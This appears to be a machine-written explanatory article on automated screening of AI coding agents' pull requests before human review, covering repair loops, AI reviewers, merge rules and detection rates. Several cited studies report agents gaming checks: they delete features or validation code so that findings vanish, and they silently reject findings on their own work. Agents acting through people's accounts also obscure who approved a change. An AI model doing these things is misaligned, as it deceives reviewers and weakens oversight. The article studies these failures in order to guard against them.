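# Automated screening of AI coding agents' code before human review

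## How AI-written code is checked before it is merged

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and submits code with little step-by-step direction from a person. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a language model working in a loop. The model issues an action, such as editing a file or starting a program, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task counts as complete. Agents can now produce whole changes to a software product, and many teams run automated checks on these changes before a person reviews them. Together, these checks are called the *screen*.

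Automated code checks are older than coding agents. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google connected a bug-finding program, FindBugs, to its review process, after which developers resolved over 1,000 of the issues it flagged. The paper also cites research in which over 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up automatic builds and tests. Two programs can now also exchange review comments and revisions, as two people used to, before a person sees the code.

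### From the task to the pull request

An online shop, for example, might want to let customers enter a discount code. A developer describes the feature in an *issue*, an entry in the team's task list, and assigns it to an agent. One such agent is Copilot cloud agent, operated by the code-hosting service GitHub. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in its own temporary computing environment, where it can read the existing code, edit files and run tests for at most 59 minutes per session. Its edits go to a *branch*, a separate line of development, so the version that customers use does not change yet.

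A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might check that a basket worth 100 euros comes to 90 euros after a ten per cent discount. Tests give firm evidence about the cases they cover but very little about others. If no test covers a customer entering the same discount code twice, the tests will pass whether or not the shop grants the discount twice.

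Static analysis programs look for faults by examining the code's text and structure without running it. The simplest, called linters, catch style problems and common mistakes. Others follow data through the program. If text that a customer types into the discount field can reach the database as part of a command, an attacker could use the field to read other customers' records. A security analyser such as GitHub's CodeQL can find that path even when every test passes. GitHub also checks newly added third-party components against a database of known malware and vulnerabilities, and scans the change for passwords and access keys.

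An *AI reviewer* is a language model or agent that reads the change and reports problems in it, usually as comments on particular lines. Because it does not depend on a fixed list of faults, it may point out the discount that applies twice, but it may also report a problem that does not exist. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) give CodeRabbit, Sourcery and PR-Agent as examples, and observe that several coding agents, including Copilot and Codex, also appear as reviewers. Each problem reported by an AI reviewer or any other part of the screen is a *finding*.

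A coding agent can try to fix the problems that automated checks find before a person reviews its code, a process called a *repair loop*. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), the agent by default runs the project's tests and linter, the security checks and the AI reviewer, and tries to fix any problems they find before requesting human review. In June 2026, GitHub extended the security part of this loop to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Reviewers therefore see the code after some of its more visible faults have been removed. The session log records what the checks found and what the agent did about it.

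Reviewers receive the code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that an author submits for checking before it joins the shared codebase. It shows the added and removed lines with a title and a description. The description matters because reviewers don't start out knowing the author's reasons for the change, but human authors have often neglected it. In a set of 333,001 GitHub pull requests that Kamalı and colleagues cite, 34% of the descriptions were empty.

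Agents appear to have improved the descriptions of changes but left more authors unable to explain their changes. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large multinational software company. Compared with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 47% of those who answered the question said descriptions without the necessary context had become less common, and 20% said more common. However, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. These figures rely on recollections from a single company and cover AI-assisted work generally, not just agents.

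### Approval and merging

A person now reads the change, and may comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it. *Merging* a change means accepting it into the shared codebase. Administrators can set conditions for this, and GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the usual ones: a set number of approvals, passing results on named checks, and approval from the designated owner of any code the change touches. They can also have GitHub cancel an approval when someone adds new code afterward, so that an author can't get approval for one version and merge another. Two changes may each pass the tests but fail when combined. A *merge queue* checks for this by testing each change with the latest version of the codebase and the changes ahead of it in line.

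GitHub also bars its own agent, Copilot cloud agent, from approving or merging pull requests. The person who asked for the change cannot approve it either, because that person counts as its author. Until September 2026, approvals on GitHub came, at least in principle, from people. Now an AI reviewer's approval can count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain parts of the code.

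*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) traces 786 merged pull requests through the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji leads engineering. One fairly typical pull request changed 922 lines, and markers on its four commits indicated that an agent had taken part. The code passed the required check. A script then brought the branch up to date, an account approved that final version, the check passed again, and 0.7 minutes later the technical lead's account merged the change. The change met every condition, but agents at Bashi AI routinely acted through people's accounts, so the record shows which account approved it but not who, or what, decided to accept it.

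### What human review is for

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) drew on observations of and interviews with 17 Microsoft developers, 570 review comments sorted by content, and surveys of 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the leading motive for review, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and those mainly concerned small, low-level logic errors. Kamalı and colleagues cite similar findings from two other studies. In a study at Microsoft, 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and in a study of two open-source projects, 75% of the changes made because of review concerned maintainability.

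Maintainability is how easily other people can understand and change the code later. In the online shop, a reviewer might notice that the agent has written a second module for price reductions when one already exists. Customers would see no difference, but the next developer who changes the pricing rules would have to find both. Reviewers may also face related design questions, such as whether a discount code should combine with a seasonal sale and which part of the program should hold that rule. No test can settle these questions until somebody has decided what the right answers are.

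Review also spreads knowledge, because at least one person besides the author sees the change. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists shared ownership of the code and a record of the reasons behind it among the known benefits. What people expect from a review may depend on who is reviewing whom. *Modern Code Review*, a case study at Google, drew on 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million changes. According to published notes on the study, reviews of new team members' work served to teach them and maintain coding norms, while reviews across teams served as gatekeeping. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues called review the main way to understand what was happening in the product, and gave this as a reason for not letting a review agent run unattended.

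The remaining purpose is accountability, meaning that someone other than the author has accepted the change and can answer for that decision later. Bashi AI was preparing for a security audit, and Manji notes that an auditor can ask who approved any change and whether the checks ran first.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) disputes that people should keep this role, arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection. It draws on much the same research, including a Microsoft study's conclusion that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. The inference is reasonable for defects, because if people find few serious ones, a machine that finds more should take over the search. It is harder to extend to the other purposes of review, since a team does not come to understand its own code by having a program read it, and a program cannot answer to an auditor.

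Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that the division of labour is already changing. Of the developers who answered, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. But 62% said reviews felt less like occasions for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Opinion was split, 43% to 38%, on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase.

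### Counting what gets through

An example helps define the terms used to measure a screen. A hypothetical company's agents submit 1,000 changes each week, 100 of which contain a serious defect. The screen catches 70 of those 100. An unaided human reviewer catches half of the defects in the changes they are shown.

The *base rate* is the share of changes that contain a serious defect before a given check. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, before the screen. *Recall* is the share of real problems that a check finds:

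recall = defects found ÷ all defects present = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

*Precision* is the share of findings that are real problems:

precision = real findings ÷ all findings

The example doesn't determine precision, which depends on how often the screen also flags sound code. Suppose the screen reports at most one finding per change. If it flags 100 changes, 70 of them correctly, its precision is 70%. If it flags 350 changes to catch the same 70 defects, its precision is 20%, and four in five findings are *false positives*, meaning here findings that are wrong. The term is sometimes also used for correct findings that a developer would not act on. The two screens would be very different to work with, even though their recall is the same.

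An *escaped defect* is one that passes all checks and reaches the shared codebase. If the agent repairs all 70 defects the screen catches and introduces no new ones, the reviewer receives 1,000 changes containing 30 defects, so the base rate before human review falls from 10% to 3%.

| Arrangement | Defects caught by the screen | Defects caught by the person | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | 50 | 50 |
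| Screen alone | 70 | – | 30 |
| Screen, then person | 70 | 15 | 15 |

The numbers are illustrative but plausible. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, though results were markedly worse on private company code. For human reviewers, Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of Mozilla in which, in 54% of reviews, reviewers missed bugs in code they approved. This figure counts reviews rather than bugs, so it does not mean that reviewers caught 46% of bugs, but it gives some idea of how much careful people overlook.

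The 15 in the last row is probably too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that people can spot the defects the screen misses as easily as the rest. Yang and colleagues found that the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before merging, but 64.2% of those they had missed. People and AI reviewers seem to find some of the same bugs difficult, so the 30 left over may well be harder than average. However, the researchers collected the two sets of bugs by different methods, which may explain part of the gap.

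### Why screens have spread, and two concerns

Automated screening has spread because there is now more code than people can review. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said keeping up with reviews had become more difficult with AI-assisted authoring, while 22% said it had become less difficult. The researchers also cite a company where an order to double output with AI raised the review load to match. Manji notes that Anthropic reports merging over 30,000 changes a day.

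Automated screening may also change how people review code. Reviewers may focus on the lines the screen has flagged and overlook the others. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid's output, which includes not checking what it leaves unflagged. Reviewers may also develop *alert fatigue*, in which they stop heeding warnings, even correct ones, after too many have proved useless.

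In the example, either tendency would reduce the share of defects that the reviewer catches, which was one half. If that share fell to one in five, 24 defects would escape each week instead of 15. If the reviewer caught nothing, 30 would escape, which is still fewer than the 50 that escape a person working without the screen. But the company would have lost its only check on the defects that the screen cannot find, while still paying for the reviewer's time.

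## Deciding where the automated screen goes

Where the screen sits affects how much a human reviewer still catches, because it determines who acts on the findings and which changes a person sees. A team can run the screen in a repair loop before submission, have it comment alongside the human reviewer, use it to route changes, or let it approve them in place of a person. Many teams combine these uses.

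### Four positions

In a repair loop, the coding agent reads the screen's findings before a human reviews the code. The reviewer still sees every change, but in the earlier example the week's 1,000 changes would contain 30 serious defects instead of 100. The reviewer may still catch a defect that the screen misses, so the most harmful error is probably a wrong finding that the agent acts on. A developer can ignore a wrong finding, but an agent may rewrite sound code to satisfy it, and the reviewer can't easily tell that the rewrite was unnecessary.

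When the screen posts comments alongside the human reviewer, the author and the reviewer can both read them straight away. If the author has not yet responded, the reviewer sees the original code with all 100 defects, along with the screen's comments on 70 of them. False positives waste the most time in this arrangement, because people have to read and answer each one, and there can be many. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit to which developers had responded. The developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, mainly because the comments were wrong, redundant, outside the scope of the change or at odds with the developer's intent. Comments may also draw the reviewer's attention away from lines that have none.

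In routing, a program reads the findings first and uses a risk estimate to decide how much human review each change gets. Suppose the screen flags 350 of the 1,000 changes, including 70 of the 100 defective ones, and the team fully reviews only those 350. One in five of the fully reviewed changes now has a serious defect, while the other 650 changes include 30 defective ones and get a lighter look or none. The most harmful error is therefore giving a dangerous change a low risk score. OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, has its AI reviewer rate each pull request as low, medium or high risk. Wang and Smith write in *The Verification Stack* that high-risk pull requests go to a human architect and do not merge automatically.

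When the screen approves changes in place of a person, the merge rules act on its verdict and nobody has to read the findings. Meta already approves some changes automatically. A missed defect does the most harm here, because no later check can keep it out of the shared codebase. Many projects already merge some changes without human review, whether or not a screen has approved them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, on average, projects merged 34.5% of their agent-written pull requests without human review, compared with 30.5% of human-written ones.

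### The repair loop step by step

The loop starts when the agent submits a version not yet meant for human review. In OpenHands' procedure, the agent opens a draft pull request so that automatic merging and deployment don't start early. It marks the pull request as ready only once every check passes, however many rounds that takes. Screening can start even earlier, with a smaller model scoring how likely the agent's attempt is to succeed while the agent is still working. A low score can end the attempt or trigger a new one. In Kamalı and colleagues' proposal, a human author must verify the draft before submitting it and may ask for another round of automated review.

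The screen then reports its findings, which help most when they are specific. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a rule specific to the project, such as a ban on data-storage code using code from the web pages. Three Claude models of different sizes tried to repair each pull request five times without help and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair. A run counted as a success only if the code compiled and kept its new feature. With findings, the success rate rose from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, from 46% to 90% for the middle one and from 45% to 93% for the largest.

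Nearly all of this gain came from rules that an agent cannot easily infer from the code. When the defect was visible in the code, the models repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs without help. Wynter also tested two models with comments from GitHub Copilot's reviewer, run on its default settings without project-specific rules, and neither model's repair rate changed significantly. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure. The checker could detect all 31 planted defects, so the experiment measures what agents do with a correct finding and gives little idea of how often a screen would produce one.

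When the agent revises its code, it can make a finding disappear without fixing the problem. For example, if a new file contains a forbidden connection between two parts of the program, deleting the file removes both the connection and the feature. Working alone, the largest model removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs. CodeAssure has a separate check that reports such deletions. With this check on, the small, middle and large models removed features in 7, 2 and 0 of 125 runs, compared with 19, 29 and 17 with it off. The check looks for missing or emptied files, so it did not catch Python repairs in which the agent kept the file but deleted the validation code that the pull request was supposed to add.

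An incomplete finding can also make an agent fix less than it would have alone. One planted defect broke four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one of those calls. In four of five runs, the smallest model corrected that call and stopped. Without any findings, it had repaired all four calls every time.

Needless edits are harder to attribute to the automated screen. On five pull requests with no defect, two models each changed the code in 12 of 15 runs after receiving Copilot's comments, but they also edited defect-free code in most runs when simply told to review it. When CodeAssure reported nothing, the agents did not change the code.

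### When the loop should stop

Every further round can repair a wrong program or break a correct one. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, express the balance as an equation. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct now, *a* the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and *b* the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more revision then changes the share of correct programs by:

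change = (1 − *q*) × *a* − *q* × *b*

Suppose a round of revision repairs a fraction *a* of wrong programs and breaks a fraction *b* of correct ones. Another round will, on average, break more programs than it repairs once the fraction already correct, *q*, exceeds *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If revisions repair 40% of wrong programs and break 10% of correct ones, for example, the team should stop when more than 80% are correct.

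Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing a small model to revise 30 short Python programs three times, whether or not the programs still needed revision. When the model received detailed, current test results, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. By the end, the model had produced a correct version and then broken it in 16.0% of the attempts. When the feedback was only pass or fail, the share of correct programs stayed between 70% and 72%, so extra revisions don't always lower it.

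Feedback about the wrong version does more harm. In a second experiment, a larger model spoiled 34 of 135 correct programs after receiving a failure report for a different, faulty version, compared with 4 of 135 when the report described the current code. The paper's remedies are to tie each test result to the exact code it describes, keep the last version that passed, and let the agent answer that no change is needed or hand the problem to a person. These safeguards can also prevent successful repairs. When several were tried together, spoiled programs fell from 13 of 135 to none, but successful repairs fell from 100 of 135 to 93.

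The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that this wastes rounds on easy work and can cut hard work short, and proposes stopping once the output no longer changes or improves. Some loops never settle, however. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), agents repairing automated tests failed to settle in 3 of 10 groups of scenarios. One group generated 113 consecutive reports, using all 16 allowed retries each time, without producing a test that would run.

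A clean result may also be luck, because an AI reviewer can report different problems each time it reads the same material. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a case study of a single system, stopped checking after the first clean pass, in round nine, but recommends waiting for two in a row. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) adds a spending limit, a test for lack of progress and human approval for anything irreversible. *Adversarial Review* (2026) requires an AI reviewer and an AI critic to agree on the findings before the agent edits anything. If they still disagree after seven rounds, the user has to step in.

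For the shop's discount-code feature, a sensible rule might allow three rounds and keep the last version that passed all the tests. If the same finding came back twice, the agent would stop and pass the change to a developer with that finding attached.

### What the loop hides

After a successful loop, the reviewer sees tidy code and passed checks, but the places where the agent struggled can show where to look. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added automatic responses to FastAPI, a framework for building web services. A test of which of several settings should take precedence failed. The agent corrected the code, and all 11 tests in that group passed. An AI reviewer with access to the agent's work record followed up on the earlier failure by trying a case with more layers of settings, and found that precedence was still wrong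 there.

Luo and colleagues measured this effect on 339 agent-written changes, using a reference list of problems that a model had drawn up by comparing each change with a known solution. AI reviewers found 23.0% of these problems when given only the finished change and the codebase, 25.9% when given the full work record, and 30.4% when given a version that turned the record into specific questions. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of the full record. The study did not include human reviewers, but they are unlikely to read more of it, so a short list of failed attempts and untested assumptions would probably help them more than the raw log.

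The loop can also hide findings that the agent rejected. An agent has to be able to reject findings, since many are wrong, but this lets it judge objections to its own work before anyone else has seen them. For instance, it might decide that customers may use a discount code twice because the task did not forbid it, when the shop should make that decision. On GitHub, a reviewer would have to open the session log to notice. Rejected findings would be harder to overlook if the pull request listed them with reasons.

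### An industrial study from 2024

Before agents took over the repairs, human developers sometimes fixed their code between an automated review and a human one. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) analysed 4,335 pull requests from three software projects at Beko, a home appliance company. Of these, 1,568 came after Beko introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4, and the rest served as the baseline. The bot commented on each new pull request, and the developer's colleagues could add their own comments.

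Code authors had to label how they had dealt with each bot comment, and they marked 73.8% of 1,408 comments as resolved, meaning that they had made the suggested change. They also added 88 commits, or saved sets of edits, after the bot's review and before any human comments, and 69 after human comments. The 88 commits suggest that some code improved before a colleague looked at it. But 157 commits is a small total for more than 1,000 resolved comments. One commit can deal with several comments, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some code authors may have chosen "resolved" for comments they had not acted on.

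The bot did not clearly reduce the reviewers' work. Human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 per pull request, which was not statistically significant, while the bot averaged 3.65. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Results varied widely between projects. In one, human comments fell from 0.37 to 0.08 and closure time roughly halved, while in another both rose. There was no comparison group without the bot, and much of the data came from the summer holiday period, so other causes are possible. One developer complained that every fix set off a new review, often with redundant comments, as happens when a review loop has no stopping rule.

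OpenHands reports that its average time to merge has fallen 58% since it introduced its own reviewer. This is a vendor's figure for its own project, and it has no comparison group.

### How AI-to-AI reviews run and end on GitHub

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received an AI review. The number with AI reviews rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to around 80,000 in the third. In 208,145 of these pull requests, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The first review usually arrived within minutes. Products did not appear to review their own code more leniently. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other agents, though the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty.

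These data do not show what happened next. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. In 928 of them, an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, which was its own in 94% of cases. Only 30.9% of these 928 conversations led directly to a related change in the merged code, compared with 47.6% when people reviewed each other's work. Of all the conversations that an AI reviewer started, between 85% and 87% ended with its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions, far fewer than Beko's labels would lead us to expect, compared with 56.5% of suggestions from people.

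Whole pull requests also fared worse when only AI reviewed them. In a sample of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45.20% of those with only AI reviewers were merged and 34.88% were abandoned, compared with 68.37% and 21.60% of those with only human reviewers. People may choose to review the changes they already want, so AI review may not have caused the difference. Public conversations also miss loops that finish inside the agent's own environment before a pull request opens. Still, this evidence suggests that posting AI comments on an agent's pull request is not enough to create a repair loop. The loop also needs a way to make the agent respond and a person to take over when it can't.

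### Matching the position to the conditions

| Position | Conditions that favour it | Reasons to choose another |
|---|---|---|
| Repair loop before submission | Findings are precise and give a location; the agent can run the tests; the loop has a limit and keeps a record | Many findings call for a product or design decision |
| Comments beside the human reviewer | A person reads every change anyway; findings need human judgement; few are false | Reviewers already have more comments than they can answer |
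| Routing | Agents produce more changes than people can read closely; the team has compared its risk scores with past defects | Serious defects often turn up in changes with low scores |
| Approval in place of a person | Changes are small and easy to reverse; tests are thorough; the team knows how much the screen misses | An auditor or customer expects a person to answer for each change |

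## Choosing the checks and finding out what they miss

A screen can stop only the defects that its checks can detect, so the team setting it up needs to know what kinds of defect each check finds and whether a second check would find any that the first misses.

### What each kind of check can detect

A *type* is the kind of value a piece of code takes or returns, such as a number, a date or a customer record. A type checker compares types across the whole program before the program runs. If the shop's discount function expects a number and the new form passes it text, the type checker reports the mismatch, even in lines that no test runs. But it won't catch code that treats a discount of ten per cent as ten euros, because both are numbers.

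A type checker can catch some errors only if the code declares the relevant types. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 language models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. On programs chosen to provoke this kind of error, 57% of the conversions changed the program's results, although the new code ran without raising an error. A type checker can catch the mistake if the function declares that it returns a whole number, and a test can catch it if whoever wrote the test thought to divide an odd number by two.

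Tests can miss even the main purpose of a change. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports model-written code that passed every test without implementing the fix or feature, in cases where the original change had added no test for it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a strengthened set of tests rejects 18.6% of 14,446 agent-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misreading of the task into both, and the tests then pass even though the code is wrong.

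Static analysis can find faults that ordinary tests rarely trigger. One recurring fault in model-written code, according to *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), is the unclosed stream, where the program opens a file or connection and never releases it. A test that opens one file will pass, because problems appear only when thousands have been left open. The method's weakness is that somebody has to write a rule for each type of defect, as *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) points out. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) cites research in which two common security analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, often missed code that manual review had confirmed was insecure.

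Static analysis tools can miss nearly all flaws of a type that no rule describes. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, ran six such tools on 90 model-written programs in which a mathematical solver had proved a security flaw. In a typical case, a program multiplies the number of items by the size of each to work out how much memory to reserve. If the product is too large for the computer's number format, it wraps round to a small number, and the program then writes past the end of the memory it reserved. The six tools together flagged 2 of the 90 programs, and CodeQL flagged none. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analyser picked out the flaws, so the sample cannot include any that the six tools detect and theirs does not. The result shows a gap in what the six tools detect, but it is little evidence of their general quality.

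AI reviewers can find some of the flaws that these tools miss. When Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of the flawed programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models identified 70 as vulnerable. The test included only flawed programs, so it does not measure how often the models would flag safe code. An AI reviewer can also compare the code with the task description, which a static analyser cannot do. In the discount example, the checks would divide the work roughly as follows.

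| Defect in the discount feature | Check most likely to catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The form passes text where the code expects a number | Type checker | The project does not declare types |
| Ten per cent off 100 euros comes to 95 euros | Test | Nobody wrote a test with the right answer |
| Text typed by a customer reaches the database as a command | Security analyser | The text passes through a component that no rule covers |
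| A customer can use the same code twice | AI reviewer | The task description does not mention repeated use |
| A second pricing module duplicates an older one | Human reviewer | The reviewer does not know the older module |

### Why a second check may add little

In the earlier example, a week's changes contain 100 serious defects and the screen catches 70. Suppose the team adds a second check that would also catch 70 of the 100 if it worked alone. Its value now depends entirely on how it does with the 30 defects that are left:

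combined recall = recall of the first check + share it misses × recall of the second check on those misses

Suppose there are 100 defects and each of two checks catches 70 of them. If the checks miss defects independently of each other, the second catches 70% of the 30 that the first missed, which is 21, so the combined recall is 91%. If both checks miss exactly the same defects, the second catches none of the 30 and the combined recall stays at 70%.

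| How the misses overlap | Caught by the second check among the 30 left | Combined recall | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21 | 91% | 9 |
| Partly shared | 9 | 79% | 21 |
| Identical | 0 | 70% | 30 |

A weaker check can therefore be the better choice. If it catches only 40 of the 100 defects by itself, but those include 15 of the 30 that the screen misses, 15 defects would escape. With the stronger check, which misses some of the same defects as the screen, 21 would escape.

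Separate programs written by AI agents share many of their mistakes. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 versions of one program, written by varied agents and models in several programming languages, and ran them on a million random inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average. When three versions voted on each answer, the average fell to 131. If the failures had been independent, the average for three versions would have been below one, because two of the three would have had to fail on the same input by chance. Voting still removed two thirds of the failures, and many combinations of three had no failures. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and choosing a different agent does not help much when every agent misreads the same sentence.

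Shen and colleagues measured fairly directly what an AI reviewer adds after the tests. They selected 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. No other combination of model and effort accepted less than 45%, so the best recall on what the tests had missed, the measure used in the calculation above, was about 55%. Across all combinations, the models rejected the change in 27 of 315 reviews of sound changes.

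That 55% may understate the reviewer's performance. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test checked for something the task may not have required, so accepting them may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds a review tool, but the results don't make such tools look good, and the paper concludes that no setting makes a strong gate.

The calculation changes when one check filters another's output. Some teams use a language model to discard a static analyser's false warnings. The model reviews only what the analyser has reported, so it cannot add to the defects found, and it may discard some real ones. If the analyser catches 70 defects and the filter wrongly discards a tenth of them, 63 remain. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that coding agents can remove most of the false positives of security analysers, at the risk of suppressing real vulnerabilities.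 Such a filter may well be worth having, but the team should not count it as a second check.

### Building a test from bugs that people confirmed

To find out what an AI reviewer misses, a team needs real changes with known bugs. Many earlier benchmarks treated human review comments as the right answers, which penalises an AI reviewer for reporting a valid problem that people overlooked. For CRBugBench, published in October 2026, Yang and colleagues used bugs that people had confirmed and fixed.

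The researchers chose popular, active GitHub projects written in Python, Rust, C#, Java or JavaScript/TypeScript, taking one project per application area for each language. Half of the bugs came from reviews where a person had caught the problem before the code was merged. The researchers started with 1.4 million discussion threads and removed comments written by bots or by the change's own author, as well as comments that developers had rejected. A language model then went through a sample of 8,639 threads and discarded those about style, naming and other matters that were not bugs, which left 865 threads.

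The other half had escaped review. To find these, the researchers started with 57,725 bug-fixing pull requests, each linked to a written report of the bug. For a sample of these, they traced the repaired lines back to the pull request that had last changed them. This method can identify the wrong change, such as one that only reorganised the code, so a language model checked whether the earlier change had introduced the bug. After further screening, 689 bugs remained.

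The researchers drew 500 tasks from each of the two collections, for a total of 1,000 from 98 projects. They inspected 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected from the material available. They used the same method to produce another 800 tasks from two repositories belonging to one large company. These repositories averaged more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the public projects.

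In each task, the AI reviewer received the change, its title and description, and the codebase as it stood at the time, without any later history. It had restricted internet access and was not told that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings from most to least severe. Three language models from different developers then compared each finding with the known bug, and a majority vote decided whether they matched. The panel's decisions agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own on the 40 reviews that both scored. The main score is the share of bugs that appear among the first five findings.

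### What the AI reviewers found and missed

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, named 47.7% of the public bugs in its first five findings. Claude Opus 5, from July, reached the 71.9% mentioned earlier (79.6% of the bugs caught before merging and 64.2% of those found later). Of all the correct findings the models produced, 89% were among the first three on the list. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 78% of Opus 5's score for 21% of the price.

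On the company's own repositories, the scores of the four models tested fell by up to 25.5%. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. The researchers also point to the models' lack of specialised knowledge. Another possible reason is that the models' training data included some of the public code, and perhaps its later fixes, but cannot have included the private code. A company that buys an AI reviewer based on its public scores should expect it to do worse on the company's own code.

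Visibility was also the strongest influence Yang and colleagues found on whether a reviewer caught a bug. The odds of detection, meaning the chance of finding a bug divided by the chance of missing it, were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. A hidden bug with a 50% chance of being caught would have about a 72% chance if it were visible. Reviewers were less likely to catch bugs in large changes. When a change was one standard deviation larger than average on a logarithmic scale, the odds were 0.59 times as high, which would lower a 50% chance to 37%.

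Bugs were harder to catch in changes that mixed source code, tests and configuration than in uniform ones. They were also harder to catch in pull requests meant to fix a bug, perhaps because the reviewer focused more on whether the fix worked than on what else it might break. Severe bugs were easier to catch than minor ones, and usability problems were especially hard to catch. The programming language and the overall size of the codebase made no clear difference once the researchers had allowed for the other factors. A team can act on some of these findings by having its agents submit small changes that each do one thing.

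When the reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. They opened that file in 95.6% of runs, reported some problem in it in 80.2%, and reported the bug itself in 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and only about 8% of their steps ran any code. Sometimes they found the bug because they ran code. When reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 retrieved archived web pages, ran the new code on them and reported that it worked for only two of nine pages.

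Some failures came from relying on the author's explanation of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition didn't do what a code comment and the pull request's description said it should, yet every model approved the change. Coding agents write fluent descriptions of their changes, so this failure may matter more for their code than for the human-written code in the benchmark. Comments and descriptions don't affect the result of a test that runs the code.

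CRBugBench measures only recall. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per change, and nobody checked whether the ones that did not match the known bug were correct, so the benchmark gives no false-positive rate. A reviewer that makes many doubtful comments could still score well. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them before coding agents existed, and agents may make different mistakes. The collection also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so the score does not reflect how well a reviewer catches them.

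### What a human reviewer adds

Yang and colleagues estimate that a person and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The figure follows from the way they built the benchmark. Of every 100 public bugs, human reviewers had caught 50 before merging and missed 50. The AI reviewer found 64.2% of the 50 that people had missed:

combined recall = 50% + 50% × 64.2% = 82.1%

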